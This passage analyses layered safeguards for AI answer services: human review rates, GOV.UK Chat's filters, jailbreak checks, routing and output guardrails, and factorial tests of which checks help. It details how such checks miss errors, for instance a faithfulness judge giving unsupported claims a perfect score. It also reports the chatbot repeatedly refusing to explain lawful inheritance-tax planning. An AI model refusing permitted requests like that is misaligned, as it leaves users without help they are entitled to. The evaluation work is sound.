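At a catch rate of 65%, the margin of error is 21 percentage points with 20 planted errors and 7 with 200. A service can therefore measure its whole team long before it can judge one adviser fairly. The planted errors should come from real past mistakes, including omissions, because invented ones tend to be easier to catch. An AI checker in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* scored 0.939 on errors the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians had curated. Software must also stop the planted answers from reaching users.

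The operator can use the same records to set a limit on workload, since these studies give no tested figure. In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, the 1,480 flagged answers would take 111 hours. If advisers catch fewer planted errors late in a shift, the operator can tell roughly where the limit should be.

Reviewers need the authority to reject a draft, but authority alone doesn't make them good at reviewing. People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, yet on average the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. *From authoring to editing* adds that a reviewer must be competent and must actually do the review, and that published studies of AI-written medical notes measure neither. In an office, a manager who counts answers per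 hour can also discourage reviewers from rejecting drafts without forbidding it.

### The cost of editing

Correcting a bad draft can take longer than writing a good answer. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied this at Dartmouth using 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians. They used most of the exchanges to train models and several hundred for testing. For each test message, software compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into the reply.

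By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by only 25% to 26%, but using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce it by 24%. Much of the measured editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, and a busy doctor would probably accept a sound draft in someone else's words. The study did not measure editing time, but Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that editing may take longer than writing, and leaves the timing to future work.

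The more useful finding for reviewers is that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2%. In one case, a woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. An adviser who asks the carer about the mother's benefits makes the same kind of correction, so the review screen should make it easy to discard a draft and send a question instead.

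Studies of real use also find modest time savings. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply at NYU, though time spent reviewing and editing might offset this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots seldom used the drafts, nearly always needed to edit them, and did not consistently save time.

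A reviewer can correct an answer by telling the model what to change. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) tried this with nine ophthalmologists answering 144 questions about cataract surgery. It took less effort than editing by hand but introduced new errors, so the reviewer has to read the revised answer again.

Most measures that improve the catch rate take more of reviewers' time, including judging before reading, checking twice and working through fewer answers per shift. A service should reserve these for answers where an error would have serious consequences. Printing a passage next to a claim, by contrast, saves time.

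### When better safeguards make reviewers less watchful

Better retrieval or source checking leaves reviewers with fewer errors to find, and people tend to watch a reliable machine less closely. The researchers who ran the simulation suspect this is why the doctors missed so many of the errors, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no serious error.

None of these studies varied the AI's error rate to measure its effect on the catch rate. Dratsch and colleagues first gave every radiologist ten correct suggestions, so their experiment can't show how much those ten mattered. The AI was also wrong far more often in these experiments than in a good service. It was wrong in 22% of the drafts in the simulation, 30% of the later mammograms and 50% of the cases in the traffic-light trial. In the 10,000-answer example, 38% of the flagged answers are wrong, which is within that range. A reviewer who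 reads unflagged answers, of which fewer than 3% are wrong, may be much less alert than the participants in these experiments.

The possible damage has a limit. If a share $r$ of answers is wrong and reviewers who read them all miss a share $m$ of the errors, a share $rm$ of answers goes out wrong, which can't exceed $r$. Suppose better retrieval cuts $r$ from 4% to 2%, but reviewers relax and their miss rate doubles from 35% to 70%. The share that goes out wrong is 1.4% both before and after, so users gain nothing from better retrieval.

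But the miss rate can't rise above 100%, so any improvement that brings $r$ below the old value of $rm$ must help, even if the reviewers then catch nothing. Cutting errors by more than 30% is enough if reviewers already miss 70% of them, as the doctors roughly did, but the cut must be more than 65% if they miss only 35%. A service with good reviewers therefore has the most reason to measure their catch rate again after each improvement.

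## Assembling the safeguards in one service: GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat uses the guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's website, to answer questions about government services. It combines retrieval, source links and automatic checks, but no adviser reads an answer before the user does. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built the first prototype in July 2023 and launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK app in May 2026.

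*GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record from the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes the design as of October 2025. *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, a GDS engineering account from May 2026, explains the changes that led to the version GDS tested in the app in 2025. GDS can swap in newer models, so today's version may differ from both descriptions.

### The path of a question

Suppose the carer types the question about Carer's Allowance into the app. In the October 2025 design, a filter first rejects any question containing personal data in a fixed format, such as an @ sign inside unbroken text (an email address) or 16 digits in a row (a bank card). This protects privacy but doesn't prevent false answers. The carer's earnings get through, as they should, but the mother's name and diagnosis probably would too.

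A language model also checks for jailbreaking, where a user tries to trick the system into giving an inappropriate answer. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 such attempts during two pilots, all unsuccessful, though that count would not include any attempt that nobody recognised.

The next safeguard is routing, in which a language model classifies the question and chooses from a fixed set of responses, such as returning a greeting, declining to give advice or answering from the guidance. Since the first pilot, it has also been able to ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. Routing addresses questions that the guidance can't answer and questions that the model would otherwise have to guess at. The router could easily treat the carer's question as clear, because nothing in its wording shows that the mother's benefits matter. It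 could also be too cautious and decline "Can I get Carer's Allowance?" as a request for advice.

The software then searches an index of guidance, which in October 2025 covered about 100,000 of GOV.UK's 700,000 pages. These pages were split at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. Each passage keeps its headings and a description of its page, so a sentence about "the limit" is less likely to be separated from the year it applies to. The software ranks passages by how similar they are in meaning to the question, then gives more weight to the types of document that tend to be current and authoritative.

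GOV.UK's publishing system also sends the index a new copy of a page whenever staff publish or update it. This protects well against answers that use the old £151 earnings limit, provided staff update every page that mentions it. Retrieval can still miss a condition. Each page is split into about seven passages, and the one containing the rule about the mother's benefit may rank too low to reach the model. The index also leaves out some guidance, such as the tax authority's detailed manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

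In October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers. It was instructed to use only the GOV.UK passages, ignore what it had learned in training and identify the content it used. GDS says this approach improved accuracy and kept invented links out of the answers. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the model gives a partial answer. It can still misread a passage, leave out a condition or add something from its training.

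Another call to a language model checks the finished answer. The Government Digital Service (GDS) developer documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (last updated April 2026), says this check looks for problems such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The transparency record adds tone, quality and any advice the answer might contain. GDS keeps the full list of rules private, but the documentation doesn't describe comparing the answer with the retrieved passages. The check may therefore block offensive answers but miss factual errors, such as a wrong earnings limit.

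Finally, the app displays the answer with links to its sources and a reminder to check them. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) shows an example with two links below an answer about capital allowances. A user who doubts a statement can use the links to check it, but still has to find the relevant sentence on the page.

### The user as reviewer

The transparency record's entry for human review mentions only the user as a reviewer. This is a weak form of oversight, because people who ask about a rule usually don't know its exceptions. Unlike a benefits adviser, the carer may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

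The government's name may also make users less careful. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users in the first trial with the public underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. Which? explains that people who follow a wrong answer about tax still owe the tax and may face a penalty. They are unlikely to be able to use the chatbot's error as a defence, because they are repeatedly reminded to check its answers.

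GDS staff review some answers, but only after users have received them. The system keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and automatic monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for a person to examine. This can improve later answers but may not help the person who received a wrong one. Which? reports that the government stores conversations separately from login identities. This is good for privacy but could make it hard to send that person a correction.

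Advisers could read every answer before delivery only if the service stayed small. Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that some government call centres take about 100,000 calls a day, and that the government thinks the chatbot could handle up to half of such queries. Reviewing 50,000 answers at three minutes each would take 2,500 hours of staff time a day. Sending only the riskiest questions to advisers would be more realistic, and GDS is working on a way to hand users over to departments' support staff.

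### One model in three roles

In October 2025, GOV.UK Chat used Claude Sonnet 4 to route questions, write answers and check them. If the model misinterprets how a rule applies, all three steps may fail together: the routing step doesn't trigger a clarifying question, the answer leaves out the condition, and the checking step misses the omission. The steps have different instructions, so their failures probably overlap less than those of three runs of the same prompt would. GDS could measure the overlap by recording which steps missed each known error.

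Replacing the checker with another company's model would have limited benefit if its instructions still covered only tone and forbidden content, because even a checker that followed them perfectly would pass many factual errors. To catch those errors, it would first need the retrieved guidance and an instruction to compare the answer with it.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) does use other companies' models to evaluate the chatbot. Its *govuk-chat-evaluation*, a set of tools for testing each component separately, can use Amazon's Nova models as judges, and a newer test uses an OpenAI model. This is a sensible precaution against shared mistakes, but these judges help developers compare versions of the service and don't stop wrong answers from reaching users.

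### From 76% to 90% accuracy

GDS tested the chatbot with the public in stages, changing the model each time. The web pilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o (ITPro, *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*).

| | First experiment (2023) | Web pilot (from late 2024) | App pilot (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
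| Users | 1,000 invited | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | – | 23,838 | 2,670 |

Accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics by March 2026. Subject experts and automatic tools scored the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed were correct on one part of the question but left out another. The remaining 10% includes both harmless gaps and omissions that could cost someone money, so it is not a hallucination rate.

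The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 got none.

The share of inaccurate answers fell by 58%, from 24% to 10%, but the improvement should not be credited to layering alone. A newer model alone can bring a fall almost as large, as OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 Instant. Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and advances in the models.

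Several other parts changed too. The first experiment treated whole pages as passages, which made some too long for the model to use. GDS later split the pages at their headings, added routing and weighting by document type, and rewrote the instructions. The users also changed, since the web pilot recruited people from business support pages and the app pilot was open to questions on any topic. The published scores are for whole versions of the service, so they don't show how much each change mattered. Measuring that would require running the same questions through versions that each lack one part.

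The pilots also don't show whether the chatbot is better than a person. The minister then responsible for digital government called the chatbot "much more accurate than the human context", according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*. The article points out that an adviser can ask for more information, look up someone's circumstances or refer them to a colleague. A fair comparison would follow callers and chatbot users until their questions were settled, then count how many in each group had the right answer.

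### Speed against checking

An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. The most capable models were slower, and GDS had chosen accuracy over speed. Users found the wait acceptable, but in a study with 144 participants, satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster answers.

Each check that runs after the model has written its answer adds to the wait. In July 2024 the team had to choose between checking each rule with a separate model call and checking them all in one call. Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the team chose the single call, which was faster and cheaper and had tested well. However, the single call needed a more complicated prompt, which could itself cause failures, and gave less insight into why an answer had failed. The team accepted that some inappropriate answers would get through during a closed pilot, but wanted to watch the false alarm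 rate closely.

GDS is considering streaming, which displays the start of an answer while the model writes the rest. Users liked it in tests, but it conflicts with any check that needs the finished answer. Software could instead check each paragraph before displaying it. This would work for forbidden phrases but less well for omissions, because a condition missing from the first paragraph may appear in the last.

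Checking an answer against the guidance would take longer. In January 2026 the team added a "faithfulness" test to its evaluation tools. A model lists the facts in the retrieved guidance, lists the claims in the answer, compares the two lists and explains the score. In a trial run published by a developer (chaecramb, 2025, *Add faithfulness metric*), these steps took 6.3 seconds in total. Running them before sending the answer would raise the average wait to about 17 seconds, or somewhat less if the software listed the facts while the chatbot was still writing.

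At £15 an hour for a user's time, a 6.3-second delay costs about 2.6p per answer, so a check that prevented one £4,500 error in about 170,000 answers would cover the cost of the delay. The larger risk is that impatient users turn to a general chatbot, which GDS says scores lower on questions about government. A service could limit the slower check to questions about money and entitlement, where users have the most reason to wait.

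### Launch and outside tests

GDS opened the chatbot to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the chatbot had performed as well as in the recent pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If every question was within scope and the pilot's rates held, about 1,300 of the answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat*, describes the chatbot as experimental.

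Outside testers soon found errors. In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on behalf of taxpayers who can't afford advice, asked GOV.UK Chat common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when the group asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot replied that no capital gains tax would be due and didn't mention that the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value. The group's results suggested that accuracy on tax questions was below 90%, though it tested far fewer questions than GDS.

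Which? found that an answer for landlords gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance but didn't explain that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses. The answer also left out new digital reporting rules for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. When the tester asked about those rules directly, the chatbot gave a detailed answer. The guidance was therefore available, and either the search or the model had left it out of the first answer.

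The same tester also ran into apparent false alarms. The chatbot repeatedly refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, and once reported that its draft had failed the content guidelines. Making the check stricter to catch more misleading answers could easily block more of the useful ones.

These are individual examples chosen by people looking for problems, so they can't establish an error rate. They are more useful for showing which kinds of error get through the whole system.

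### The missing £100,000 limit

*The Times* reported one such error at launch. According to Public Sector Network, someone asked what would happen to their tax-free childcare, a government contribution to childcare costs, if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit that affected them at that level.

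There is a £100,000 limit on each parent's "adjusted net income", as the Treasury minister Murray (2025) confirmed to Parliament in *Childcare*. Adjusted net income is taxable income from all sources after certain deductions. The limit excludes only people above it, so someone with exactly £100,000 is still eligible, and the chatbot's conclusion may have been right. But a parent with a £100,000 salary, £50 of taxable interest and no deductions would lose the benefit. A useful answer would have included the limit and a question about other income.

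A groundedness check, which tests whether an answer follows the retrieved guidance, can pass this answer. The January 2026 faithfulness test shows how. Its score is

$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{\text{claims that the guidance contradicts}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

The judge marks each claim "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know), and only "no" lowers the score. If the search didn't retrieve the passage with the £100,000 limit, nothing in the retrieved guidance contradicts the claim that no limit applies. The judge should mark it "idk", and the answer gets a perfect score.

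In an extreme case of this from the developer's trial run, a bug meant the judge received an answer about passports without any guidance. It marked every claim it assessed "idk", and the answer still scored 1.0.

A stricter test would count "idk" against the answer and so catch unsupported claims. It could still fail if the search found the limit, because a judge might reasonably accept that a limit for incomes above £100,000 doesn't affect someone earning exactly £100,000. And if the answer were only "You would remain eligible", every claim in it would be consistent with the guidance, assuming no other income.

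Catching an omission like this requires a test for completeness. GDS scores completeness during development, using questions paired with ideal answers, but a new question from a user has no ideal answer to compare with. Listing the required conditions for each common question, as suggested earlier for Carer's Allowance, fits poorly with GDS's rule against fixes for specific queries. GDS adopted that rule because the chatbot covers so many subjects.

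A more general method would extract every income limit from the full guidance page, then require the model to mention each relevant one or ask the user about it. This would make answers longer, and the order of the sentences would matter. When the tax group asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment, the chatbot began with a firm no. It suggested only later checking whether the person's income was over the limit, which is £35,000 and applies to total taxable income. A completeness check would pass that answer, but a user who stopped after the first line would still be misled.

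## Testing whether the combination beats its best single part

To find out what each safeguard in a service like GOV.UK Chat contributes, an operator has to run the same questions with every combination of safeguards switched on and off. Statisticians call this a factorial design, and with three safeguards it has eight combinations.

### Eight versions of one service

Suppose a benefits service runs this test and gets the following (invented) results.

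| Safeguards switched on | Delivered answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Retrieval | 5.0% |
| Source check | 6.0% |
| Human review | 6.5% |
| Retrieval and source check | 4.0% |
| Retrieval and human review | 3.0% |
| Source check and human review | 4.5% |
| All three | 2.8% |

When retrieval is off, the source check looks for evidence after the model has written its answer, and the service selects answers for human review based on their subject when the source check is off.

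The full system has to beat retrieval alone, the best single safeguard, which leaves 5.0% of answers wrong. Comparing it only with the unaided model would credit the combination with what retrieval does by itself. The full system does beat retrieval alone, but retrieval and human review together do almost as well without the source check.

All eight versions should answer the same share of questions, because a version that declines more often will usually deliver fewer errors even if it is no better at detecting them. In an experiment in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, withholding the worst-scoring half of the answers raised accuracy from 65.1% to 76.0% among those that remained. The operator can adjust each version's threshold for abstaining until they all answer, say, 90% of questions.

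The versions should also cost the same. If checking and review add 40p to each answer, the fair comparison is with retrieval that also gets an extra 40p per answer, perhaps for a stronger model or for staff who keep the documents current. That version might well do better than 5.0%.

Human review is harder to test because reviewers remember questions they have already seen. Four versions of the system include review, so each question needs four reviewers or long gaps between sessions. The graders shouldn't know which version produced an answer.

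Tests of this kind are practical. *LLMpedia* (2026), a paper on a system that writes encyclopedia articles from a model's memory, reports results on 500 articles for all eight combinations of three settings, which were a "self-grounding" step, the style of prompt and the amount of reasoning. These settings differ from the three safeguards here, so the results don't apply to them directly. Self-grounding with the more careful prompt cost about a third more and raised precision by only 1.6 percentage points, and the developers left both out of their large-scale runs.

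### How many questions the test needs

If two versions with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ answer separate sets of questions, each set needs roughly

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions. The 1.96 keeps the risk of reporting a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling a 5% error rate from a 3% one takes about 1,500 questions per version.

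Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces this number, because only the questions on which exactly one version is wrong matter. If those make up a share $\psi$ of all questions, and the error rates differ by $d$, the test needs about

$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{\psi}{d^2}$$

questions. A combination that corrects 2% of answers and spoils none needs about 400. One that corrects 3% and spoils 1% has the same net benefit but needs about 800.

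Small contributions are much harder to detect. In the invented table, the source check lowers the error rate from 3.0% to 2.8% when the other two safeguards are on. Confirming that difference would take about 110,000 questions per version if each version answers a separate set, or about 4,000 in total if both answer the same questions and the check never makes a correct answer wrong. Most services can't grade that many, so they would have to say they don't know whether the check helps.

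### What removing a part shows

Many developers skip the full design and run an ablation, removing one part at a time. The measured effect of removing a part depends heavily on which other parts are switched on, as the same invented figures show.

| Safeguard | Reduction when added first | Reduction when added last | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 5.0 points | 1.7 points | 3.15 points |
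| Source check | 4.0 points | 0.2 points | 1.90 points |
| Human review | 3.5 points | 1.2 points | 2.15 points |

A developer who removes human review, then the source check, then retrieval would credit the source check with 1 point. Another developer who removes retrieval before the source check would credit the source check with 4 points, even though both use the same eight error rates.

Removing one part at a time from the full system avoids this dependence on order but undervalues parts that overlap. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which two parts do the same essential job and either is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear worthless, although removing both would severely harm performance. The last column of the table shows Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts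 can be added and always sum to the total improvement (7.2 points here).

Shapley values share out credit fairly but are a poor guide to which parts to keep. The source check is credited with 1.90 points, but this service would lose only 0.2 points without it. The middle column is the right one for deciding what to keep, provided the operator removes one part at a time and measures again after each removal.

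The test also needs to define what it means to switch a part off. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied a security filter of their own design that sends borderline inputs to a classifier and blocks any that remain unresolved. Over 25,000 prompts, switching off the classifier changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what happened to the inputs it would have judged. When they left everything else running and fixed the classifier's verdict as "harmless", the classifier could release only 152 inputs. Most of the protection credited to the classifier came from the rule that blocks unresolved inputs by default.

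Removing human review is similarly ambiguous, because the flagged drafts can either go out unread or stay in the queue. Leaving them in the queue lowers the error rate by reducing the number of people who get an answer. A cleaner test keeps the rule for selecting drafts and replaces each reviewer's decision with automatic approval. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed 19 layered security systems. Evaluations of 16 of them measured the contribution of the parts by removing or isolating them, but only one fully explained what happened to a removed stage's inputs.

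### Three layers in a music assistant

In *Melo*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation on a working assistant that builds playlists for NetEase Cloud Music in China. The assistant's typical mistake is to misread a name. Someone who types "Africa" may want the song by Toto, but a language model tends to interpret the word as the continent.

The defence has three layers. The first looks up each name in the music catalogue, the second instructs the model on how to weigh the results, and the third uses code to block plans that match known mistakes. Wang and colleagues ran each version three times.

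| Layers switched on | Misidentified items | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 1.8 |
| Catalogue lookup | 13.4% | 0.8 |
| Lookup and instructions | 10.8% | 0.0 |
| All three | 9.6% | 2.1 |

The full defence cut the share of misidentified items by 7.8 percentage points. The paper's table attributes 4.0 of those points to the lookup, although its text describes the instructions, at 2.6 points, as the largest contribution from a single layer. The guards account for the other 1.2 points.

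All these contributions come from removing the layers in a single order. That order was partly unavoidable, because the instructions for using the lookup are useless without the lookup. But the guards could have run alone, and they might then have caught some of the errors now credited to the other layers.

The guards' contribution may also be noise. The three runs averaged 9.6% with a standard deviation of 2.1, so at least one must have been about 10.8% or higher, which is no better than the version without guards. The test set had only 298 queries, about 35% of them with ambiguous names. If the rate was calculated only on those, a difference of 1.2 points is about one query.

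The 3.8-point gap between the full defence and the lookup alone is better evidence for layering. But the gap isn't all a reduction in hallucination, because most of the failures without any defence were empty results rather than wrong names. The layers also added 2.6 and 1.8 seconds to two steps of the process. In a separate month-long trial with about a million users, people with the new product engaged more with playlists, but the trial tested the product as a whole, so it doesn't show the effect of the layers.

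### Counting the errors that two checkers share

A full factorial test gives the joint effect of the safeguards directly. An operator who wants to know why a second checker adds so little can cross-tabulate the two checkers' verdicts on answers known to be wrong. If $a$ is the number of errors that both catch, $b$ the number that only the first catches, $c$ the number that only the second catches and $d$ the number that both miss, the correlation between their misses is

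$$\varphi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* contains enough data for a rough estimate. A small model checked claims about heart disease against retrieved guidelines, and a larger model then judged a sample of the same claims. The researchers audited all 606 claims that the small model had flagged and found 284 real errors. The larger model caught 234 of them.

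The errors that the first checker missed are harder to count. The second checker reviewed a sample of 300 claims that the first had accepted, and disputed 11. A doctor who did not know the verdicts reviewed all 11 disputed claims, of which 3 were wrong, and 89 of the other 289, of which 2 were wrong. Scaling these results up to all 14,274 claims that the first checker accepted gives the bottom row of the table.

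| | Second checker caught | Second checker missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker caught | 234 | 50 | 284 |
| First checker missed | about 143 | about 309 | about 452 |

The second checker missed 18% of the errors the first caught and about 68% of those the first missed, which makes $\varphi$ about 0.49. The joint miss rate is 42%, compared with the 30% predicted by multiplying the two separate miss rates. The estimate is very rough because the bottom row is based on five errors, and the paper's 95% interval for its total runs from 95 to 963.

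The paper reports a different statistic, a Cohen's kappa of 0.505. Kappa measures how often two checkers agree, beyond chance, on all the claims they judged, including correct ones. It is close to 0.49 by coincidence, and it can't replace $\varphi$ in the joint miss formula.

The paper's tenfold cut in hallucinated content counts only errors the first checker had flagged. If the errors that checker missed stayed in the answers, the total fell from about 736 to about 501, a cut of roughly a third. Given the interval above, the cut could be anywhere between 19% and 62%.

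Measuring $\varphi$ requires many wrong answers, and a test of 1,500 answers with a 5% error rate yields only 75. If two checks each miss 10% of errors, then on average both will miss the same error less than once in this test if they are independent, and three or four times if $\varphi$ is 0.4. Chance could easily hide that difference. The operator can add wrong answers from complaints and earlier tests, but should present them to the checker exactly as the live system would. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites research in which 14 models overlooked an average of 64.5% of their own errors, but caught the same errors when they seemed to come from someone else.

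Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had far more errors to work with. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and each was wrong on about 30% of them. Kohli marked every judgement as right or wrong and computed $\varphi$ for all 36 pairs of models. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391. A standard formula turns the mean into the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

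$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli's $\varphi$ covers every kind of mistake, but a service needs separate figures for missed errors and false alarms.

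*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) also found that none of three groups of models beat the best single model on any measure. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that verify citations, found that verifiers with similar false alarm rates tended to make the same errors, so adding a second, similar verifier helps little.

### Combining a weak signal with a strong one

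*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* presents HALO, a design with six layers of defence, and argues that the share of errors reaching users is the product of the layers' separate miss rates. That holds only if the layers fail independently, which the paper does not measure. Its authors work for FlowX.AI, which sells AI software to businesses. By their own count they tested two of the six layers, but the two signals they combined both belong to the verification layer. The paper makes clear that its figures for an insurer whose hallucination rate fell from 0.28 to 0.08 are illustrative.

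The experiment used 2,700 model-written answers and summaries in which people had marked the unsupported passages. One signal came from a program that matched names, figures and phrases with the source text and checked sums, and the other from a language model acting as judge. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

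| Signal | AUROC with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | AUROC with GPT-5.4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Source matching alone | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Judge alone | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Average of the two | 0.841 | 0.837 |

Averaging made the ranking slightly worse, because it gave a weak signal as much weight as a strong one. The differences are tiny, though, and the paper gives no margins of error. On another measure, average precision, the combination did slightly better with both judges. These results show no clear gain from adding the matching score, at least by averaging.

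The paper suggests learning the weights from data, or raising an alarm when either signal crosses its own threshold, but tests neither. A third option would be to use the matching score only on text written from structured records, where it achieved 0.667, compared with about 0.57 on summaries and free-text answers.

Hintsanen (2026) tested an either-or rule in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, a small full factorial experiment with two safeguards. One was an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The other was a gate that blocked answers if they changed when the model was asked again or if they shared few words with the supplied text. Each model received 50 questions, and a correct abstention counted as a correct response.

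| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 94% | 76% | 96% |

In Hintsanen's test, the combination did no better than the instruction alone for two of the three models, and beat it by one question for the third. Like the instruction alone, it also wrongly declined one of ten answerable questions on the two better models. Hintsanen nonetheless concludes that neither safeguard was sufficient alone.

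A second test, of 100 questions with no evidence supplied, gives a stronger case for combining the instruction and the gate. The instruction made GPT-4o abstain every time but GPT-3.5-turbo only 62 times, while the gate stopped all 100 of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers. The best single safeguard therefore depended on the model. Using both protects an operator who doesn't know which one will work, or who expects to change models, even if the pair never beats the better safeguard alone.

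Adding a second measure showed a clear benefit in only one of two other experiments. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* gives average hallucination scores of 2.3 for the unaided model, 1.4 with retrieval, 1.3 with extra training and 1.2 with both. The differences among the last three could be due to chance. *EduGuard* (2026) describes a programming tutor that uses retrieval and a separate verifier. Removing the verifier nearly doubled hallucination. Replacing it with a self-check by the model that wrote the answer also made the tutor worse, which fits the evidence that models are worst at catching their own mistakes.

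### A false premise that passes every stage

Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, built a longer chain around a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The system first answers from memory and stops there if it rates its claims as reliable. Otherwise it searches trusted sources and then, if necessary, the open web. It discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks each claim against what it found. If the check keeps failing, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

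Another model compared the system's answers with the unaided model's on 586 questions. It rated the system's answer better on 365, the unaided model's better on 65, and the rest as ties. In about 14 of the 65 losses, the system had answered as if a false premise were true. For example, when asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, it found reports of his 2022 win and wrongly confirmed that win as his second.

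More checking of the same kind would probably not help, because the search and the claim check both start from the question as the user asked it. A carer's question such as "Now that Carer's Allowance has no earnings limit, can I work full time?" has the same kind of false premise. Haque and colleagues propose checking the premise before the search begins, but they haven't tested this. The true number of such failures may be higher than 14, since a question that both models answered as if the premise were true could count as a tie.

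The study compared the system only with the unaided model, so it doesn't show whether four stages beat plain retrieval. The win rates suggest that much of the gain came from retrieval. The system won 84% of the valid comparisons on questions about who held a post between certain dates, but only 50% on general knowledge questions, many of which the small model could already answer correctly.

### Medical and legal studies

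None of the medical and legal studies found for this comparison tests every combination of retrieval, source checks and human review. Most vary one safeguard and keep the others fixed or leave them out.

In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions about a planned procedure. They found hallucinations in 5 of 52 answers generated with retrieval and 15 of 39 generated without it. For four of those five, the supplied documents didn't cover the subject, so better documents might have helped more than another checker. The comparison doesn't measure what the doctors' supervision added.

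In Schwarcz and colleagues' randomised trial of law students, a person produced the final work in every group, so the trial can't isolate the effect of human review. It also had no group with an added source check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested source checking alone in *Who Checks the Citations?*, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, was 55.0%. This implies that about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Nobody measured how many of those flags a lawyer would have dismissed.

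A Chinese hospital study comes closest to testing all three safeguards. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had two junior pharmacists look for mistakes in 213 prescriptions, with and without an AI. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of these prescriptions faulty. The software retrieved the text of each drug's official leaflet for the model, and each alert included the supporting evidence from the leaflet.

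| Who reviewed | Correct overall | Faulty prescriptions missed | Sound prescriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 82.6% | 28 of 62 | 9 of 151 |
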